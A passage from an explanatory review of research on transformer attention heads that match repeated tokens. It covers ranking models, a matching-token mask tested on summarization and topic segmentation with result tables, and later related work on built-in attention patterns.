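The difference may come from how the models were trained rather than from their size. MonoBERT-large was trained to classify each document separately as relevant or irrelevant. MonoBERT-base was trained to pick out one relevant document from a group of eight, and MiniLM was probably also trained by comparing documents. When the compared documents share query words, the overlap is less useful for telling them apart, so this training would favor using other information too. Training the large model in the same way as the smaller ones could separate the two explanations.

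### Heads that respond to irrelevant documents

MiniLM heads 3.8 and 9.9 showed the opposite pattern, with larger attention weights between query and document when the document was irrelevant. Their attention from document to query was also concentrated on a few tokens, but not on identical ones. They behaved this way on web search and the other datasets.

Vast and colleagues suggest that MiniLM treats a document as relevant unless it detects signs of irrelevance. To test this, they took a query and an unrelated document, blocked all attention except from the start marker to itself, and raised that remaining weight from 0 to 1. MiniLM's predicted probability of relevance rose with the weight, with a correlation of 0.92. The correlation was 0.14 for MonoBERT-large and 0.73 for MonoBERT-base, where the probability did not rise steadily.

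The suggestion is interesting but still tentative, because the test used a single query-document pair and a model with almost all its attention blocked is far from its normal state. A simpler possible explanation is that these heads default to a particular token in the other text when there is no match, as other heads do with an attention sink.

The ablation by Lu and colleagues doesn't show whether the model adds to the score for each match or subtracts from it when matches are missing, because removing the matching heads could lower the score in either case. Testing the second possibility would require ablating heads 3.8 and 9.9. If these heads detect irrelevance, ablating them should raise the scores of irrelevant documents.

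## Training models with the pattern built in

The experiments on name prediction and ranking changed heads in models that had already learned to match tokens. Li and colleagues also trained new models in which some heads had to match tokens from the start, and measured whether these models did better than ordinary ones.

### The matching-token mask

The constraint is a mask, like the one that stops GPT-2 from attending to later tokens:

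$$M_{i,j} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } x_i = x_j \text{ or } n(x_i) = 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $n(x_i)$ is again the number of times the token $x_i$ occurs in the document. Position *i* can attend to position *j* if the mask is 1, and the attention weight is zero if the mask is 0. A repeated token can therefore attend only to its own copies, while a token that occurs once can attend anywhere.

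For "the photo shows the dog and the photo is old", with all three "the"s counted as the same token, the mask has these rows:

| Attending token | Positions it can attend to |
|---|---|
| "the" (1, 4 and 7) | 1, 4 and 7 |
| "photo" (2 and 8) | 2 and 8 |
| "shows", "dog", "and", "is" and "old" | All ten |

The head still computes scores from queries and keys, so it can learn how to divide its attention among the positions the mask allows. Suppose the second "photo" has a score of 3 for "dog", 1 for the first "photo" and 0 for everything else, including itself. Without the mask, "dog" gets 65% of the attention and the first "photo" gets 9%. With the mask, the first "photo" gets 73% and the second gets 27%.

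The mask counts each token as a copy of itself, as the printed formula for global relevance (GR) does, so an identity head would satisfy the mask. On the example sentence, every head with this mask gets a GR of 0.5, the maximum under the printed formula, whatever the head has learned.

The mask also compares vocabulary entries in every layer, so a masked head in a late layer can combine information from the contexts in which a word appears. Trained heads that match exact tokens are mostly in earlier layers, so the built-in pattern differs from what BERT learned.

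Li and colleagues also built in three other patterns. A same-sentence head lets a token attend only to tokens in its own sentence or, in the topic model, on its own side of the possible boundary. A previous-token head gives all its attention to the token before, and a next-token head gives all of it to the token after. These last two heads are fixed and compute no attention scores.

### Results in small models

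The new models had 6 layers, with 8 or 12 heads per layer. One version started with BERT's token embeddings. The basic design assigned each of the four patterns to one head in every layer, and the remaining heads learned without an assigned pattern.

The summarizers chose sentences from news articles in CNN/DM, a dataset of CNN and Daily Mail stories whose short highlights serve as reference summaries. The measure was ROUGE, which compares a model's summary with the reference. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they have in common and combines precision (the fraction of the summary's words found in the reference) and recall (the fraction of the reference's words found in the summary) into an F-score. If the reference is "the photo is old" and the summary is "the photo shows the dog", they have two words in common. Precision is 2/5, recall is 2/4, and ROUGE-1 is 44.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. ROUGE-2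 does the same with pairs of adjacent words.

The measure for topic segmentation was F1, which combines the precision and recall of predicted topic boundaries in the same way, on a scale of 0 to 1. The table shows results for ordinary models and for models with four patterned heads per layer.

| Model | CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | NYT-50, ROUGE-1 | WikiSection, F1 | Wiki-727K, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 heads per layer | 40.50 → 41.42 | 45.86 → 47.11 | 0.671 → 0.727 | 0.353 → 0.421 |
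| 12 heads per layer | 40.53 → 41.58 | 46.07 → 46.84 | 0.681 → 0.734 | 0.372 → 0.453 |
| 12 heads, BERT embeddings | 40.74 → 41.49 | 46.07 → 47.02 | 0.704 → 0.747 | 0.511 → 0.520 |

The patterns helped in all twelve comparisons. The standard deviation between random seeds was 0.03 for ROUGE and 0.002 for F1, so chance in training is unlikely to explain the gains. The patterns helped even on NYT-50 (New York Times articles) and Wiki-727K (Wikipedia articles on all subjects), which Li and colleagues had not used to find them. They trained new models on each of these datasets, so the trained weights did not carry over.

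With patterns in all 8 heads, ROUGE-1 on CNN/DM was almost the same, at 41.37, although the masks blocked 86% of position pairs. In principle this saves computation, but the paper reports no running times. With BERT embeddings and patterns in all 12 heads, F1 on Wiki-727K fell from 0.511 to 0.473, which contradicts the paper's claim that models this sparse beat the ordinary transformer in every setting.

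The 86% average also allows a rough estimate of how many tokens in these texts are repeated. The previous-token and next-token heads block nearly all pairs, and typical sentence counts give an estimate for the same-sentence heads. To bring the average to 86%, the matching mask must then block around 70% of pairs. It blocks nothing for tokens that occur once, so roughly 70% of the tokens, or a little more, must be repeated. If so, the printed GR could reach about 0.7 on such texts.

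Li and colleagues report gains of 15% for summarization and 12% for segmentation. Both figures match the average percentage by which the best patterned models narrowed the gap between the ordinary models' scores and the highest possible scores. The highest possible score is the ROUGE of the best possible choice of sentences for summarization, and an F1 of 1 for segmentation. The summarization average depends heavily on NYT-50, where the highest possible ROUGE-1 is only about 3 points above the ordinary models' score. By the same calculation, the patterns closed about 22% of the gap on NYT-50 and only 8% on CNN/DM.

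### One pattern at a time

To find out which patterns were responsible, Li and colleagues trained the 8-head model with every combination of them. They scored the CNN/DM summaries both with and without trigram blocking. The model normally takes the highest-scoring sentences, but with trigram blocking it skips any sentence that shares a three-word sequence with one it has already chosen.

| Patterns built in | CNN/DM, ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM with trigram blocking | WikiSection, F1 |
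|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.50 | 41.07 | 0.671 |
| Matching | +0.03 | +0.67 | +0.051 |
| Same sentence or context | +0.05 | +0.20 | 0.000 |
| Previous and next token | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.002 |
| Matching + same sentence | +0.84 | +0.84 | +0.047 |
| Matching + previous and next | +0.07 | +0.46 | +0.050 |
| Same sentence + previous and next | −0.01 | +0.27 | −0.004 |
| All | +0.92 | +0.86 | +0.056 |

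In ordinary scoring, matching alone adds 0.03, which is no more than the variation between seeds, and the same-sentence pattern alone adds 0.05. Together they add 0.84, about ten times the sum of their separate effects, so most of the gain seems to depend on having both.

Trigram blocking changes this result. Matching alone now adds 0.67, and the same-sentence pattern alone adds 0.20. Together they add 0.84, close to the sum of their separate gains, so the benefit of one pattern no longer appears to depend on the other.

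One explanation is that matching alone helps the summarizer find good sentences, but these sentences repeat one another. A sentence full of an article's most frequent words is likely to resemble other such sentences. Blocking repeated three-word sequences raised the matching-only model's score by 1.21, compared with 0.57 each for the ordinary model and the model with both patterns. This fits the explanation if the same-sentence heads somehow help the model avoid repetition without blocking. Counting the repeated sequences in each model's unblocked summaries would settle the question, but the paper does not report this count.

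The results are also evidence against the explanation that any restriction on attention helps a small model by leaving it less to learn. The previous-token and next-token heads are the most restricted, and using them alone made the summaries worse. A closer control would let each repeated token attend only to copies of a different, randomly chosen token with the same frequency. This would block the same number of pairs, but the tokens in the allowed pairs would not match.

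### Is the summarizer counting words?

Li and colleagues suggest that matching and same-sentence heads together let the model use term frequency. A sentence that contains an article's frequent words is more likely to state the article's main point. They compare this use of term frequency to TF-IDF, a weighting that multiplies term frequency by inverse document frequency. BM25 is based on the same two quantities.

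The mechanism could have two steps. First, in a matching head, each occurrence of "photo" gathers information from the others, so its vector changes with how often the word occurs. Then, in a same-sentence head, the sentence's start marker collects this information from the words. The summarizer uses this marker to score the sentence.

The first step is harder than it looks, because a matching head's output reveals little about how many copies there are. The count changes only the weight on each copy, so it can affect the output only if the copies' values differ, for example because of their positions.

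In *When Can Transformers Count to n?*, Yehudai, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) analysed a matching-token head. When a token appears *c* times, the head's signal is proportional to 1/*c*, and the feed-forward layer after it has to turn this back into *c*. They proved that an exact count requires the layer's width to grow in proportion to the length of the text. A head that attends equally to every token can count more simply, but only if the vectors have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has entries, which is far from true for a vocabulary the size of BERT's. The small transformers they trained on counting tasks did much worse once the vocabulary size exceeded the number of dimensions.

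A summarizer doesn't need exact counts. It may only need to distinguish a word that occurs twice from one that occurs ten times, or a repeated word from a unique one. The mask makes repeated and unique words easy to tell apart, because only unique tokens can mix in information from the whole article. The proofs therefore don't refute the term-frequency explanation, but they make a rough frequency signal much more plausible than a precise one.

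A rival explanation involves no counting. The small summarizers probably use the same sentence markers as BERTSum, and the mask as printed doesn't exempt these markers, so in a matching head each start marker can attend only to start markers. Every layer would then have one head reserved for comparing sentences and, with the same-sentence pattern, another in which each marker attends only to its own sentence. Comparing sentences would also help the model avoid repetition.

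Several experiments could separate these explanations:

- Exempt the markers from the mask and train again. If the gain disappears, it came from comparing sentences.
- Leave one sentence unchanged but replace its main words elsewhere in the article. If the model uses term frequency, the sentence's score should fall, and it should fall further in the patterned model than in the ordinary one.
- Give an ordinary model each token's count as an extra input. If this produces the same gain, term frequency is a sufficient explanation.
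- Train a small classifier to read each token's count from the model's internal vectors. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) defines a suitable target, in which the correct output for the sequence A, B, D, D, B, B is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3.

The experiments on search rankers used an approach similar to the second. Li and colleagues suggest that term frequency may be the explanation, but they ran none of these tests.

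### Why matching alone helps segmentation more

In ordinary scoring, building the pattern in helped segmentation more than summarization. Matching alone accounts for 0.051 of the total gain of 0.056 in segmentation, but only 0.03 of 0.92 in summarization. In the original BERT-based models, however, the heads with high GR for matching tokens had looked more important in the summarizer than in the topic segmentation model.

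Trigram blocking removes much of the conflict, since matching alone then accounts for 0.67 of the 0.86 benefit to summarization. The ordinary way of choosing sentences had hidden most of that benefit.

Segmentation can use the pattern more directly. If the words before a possible boundary recur after it, the topic probably continues. The model only has to detect this repetition, without scoring each sentence and then choosing several that go together.

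An importance score estimates how much a trained model depends on a head, while building in the pattern with a mask shows how much a new model gains from not having to learn it. If a small summarizer learns to match tokens on its own, the mask will add little, even if the summarizer depends heavily on matching. The amount of training data may matter, since CNN/DM has 287,226 training articles and WikiSection has fewer than 14,000. Calculating GR for the ordinary small models would show whether the summarizer had learned matching and the topic model had not.

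The amount of training data can't fully explain the results, because the four patterns together also helped on Wiki-727K, which is far larger than WikiSection. The paper doesn't test the patterns separately on Wiki-727K.

### Adding patterned heads to BERTSum

Building in the pattern unsurprisingly helps a small model, which has a lot to learn. BERTSum is a harder case because its pretrained BERT already has heads that match tokens. Li and colleagues kept those heads and added a small attention layer with four new heads alongside each of BERT's 12 layers. In one version the new heads learned where to attend, and in the other each followed one of the four patterns.

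| ROUGE-1 | CNN/DM | NYT-50 | CNN/DM, trigram blocking | NYT-50, trigram blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTSum | 42.33 | 48.37 | 42.97 | 47.58 |
| With extra heads | 42.34 | 48.56 | 42.96 | 47.78 |
| With extra patterned heads | 42.58 | 48.74 | 43.07 | 48.25 |

The middle row is a good control because it shows the effect of the extra parameters alone. On CNN/DM, the extra parameters add nothing, while the patterns add 0.24, about a quarter of what they add to the small 8-head model. On NYT-50, the patterns add 0.18, or 0.47 with trigram blocking. The improvements over the baselines were significant at the 99% level, but this kind of test accounts for variation between test articles, not between training runs.

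The new patterned heads were about a hundred times as important as the unpatterned ones, which the model barely used, by the same gradient-based score as before. In one of the small models, the patterned heads also scored higher than the unpatterned ones in nearly every layer, though the most important head was a same-sentence head in the last layer. The BERTSum experiment always used all four patterns together, so it doesn't show how much of the gain comes from matching tokens.

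BERTSum's improvement with the constraint also doesn't show what its original matching heads were for. A constraint can help a model even if the heads that inspired it did something else. The improvement could mean that the original heads match too weakly, or that they serve another purpose and the model lacked what the constraint added. Li and colleagues did not test the original heads, which would require blocking attention between matching tokens in those heads alone and measuring ROUGE.

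### Built-in matching in later models

No published study appears to have repeated the matching-token mask in a recent language model. The closest work builds in induction instead.

*In-Context Language Learning* (2024) added attention heads with no learned scores. These heads find every earlier occurrence of the last one, two or three tokens and attend equally to the tokens that came next. The test used language models with 340 million parameters and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the actual next token. Replacing two layers of a Llama-type transformer with such heads lowered perplexity by 6.7%, from 16.96 to 15.82.

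Most of this kind of gain required matching more than one token. In another architecture, GLA, heads that matched only one token lowered perplexity from 15.65 to 15.54, while a mix of heads that matched one, two and three tokens lowered it to 15.24. This loosely resembles the CNN/DM result, in which matching single tokens did little until another pattern supplied more context, though the tasks and heads differ.

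In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) studied models that replace attention with convolutions, which combine tokens using filters learned in training. These models were worse than transformers mainly at completing word pairs that had already appeared in the text, which made up 6.4% of tokens but 82% of the gap. With attention added only where a pair of tokens repeats exactly, in fewer than a tenth of the layers, the models outperformed the transformer baseline. This is strong evidence that exact repetition is useful to a language model, but the convolutional models had no attention to begin with, whereas a transformer can already learn to match tokens.

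A less rigid approach gives heads a tendency to match that training can change. Boix-Adserà and colleagues did this with the trainable identity matrix they added to the QK matrix. *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers* instead starts each QK matrix close to the identity, so similar vectors attend to each other at first. This raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on the image dataset CIFAR-10 and by more than 4 on ImageNet, with smaller benefits outside vision.

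Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, tried a weaker condition on BERT-style models by making the starting QK matrix symmetric, so that two tokens begin with equal scores for each other. A 4-layer model trained on Wikipedia reached the ordinary model's final loss in 73% fewer epochs. The reduction was 20% with 12 layers, and there was none on one smaller dataset. Symmetry does not guarantee matching, since the negative identity matrix is symmetric and gives a token's copies the lowest scores. In both this work and that of Li and colleagues, the larger or better-trained model gained less.

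Fixed attention patterns can also make a modern language model slightly worse. Li, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, froze a quarter of the heads halfway through training, choosing those whose attention hardly changed between texts. In a model with 1 billion parameters, perplexity rose by 0.51% and each later training step ran about 7% faster. A matching-token head would suit this method poorly because its attention depends on where the repeated tokens are. Still, the result suggests that the better performance with fewer connections that Li and colleagues reported in 2022 may be hard to reproduce in a large model with plenty of data.

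The mask will probably help less today, partly because larger models develop matching heads without it. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. Only 1.5% of the attention, excluding attention sinks, went to earlier occurrences of the current token. But a small group of heads in layers 15 to 22 did attend to such occurrences, and the token after the occurrence they attended to was a useful prediction of the next token.

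Oskin then added exact matching outside the network, without changing the model's weights. An index finds earlier sentences that contain the unusual words in a request, and the system makes those sentences' stored keys and values available to the model before it reads the request. On RULER, a test of how models handle long documents, Llama-3.1-8B scored 70.8 with this method at 128,000 tokens, compared with 69.9 for full attention. Mistral-7B scored 67.8 at 32,000 tokens, compared with 75.5 for full attention.
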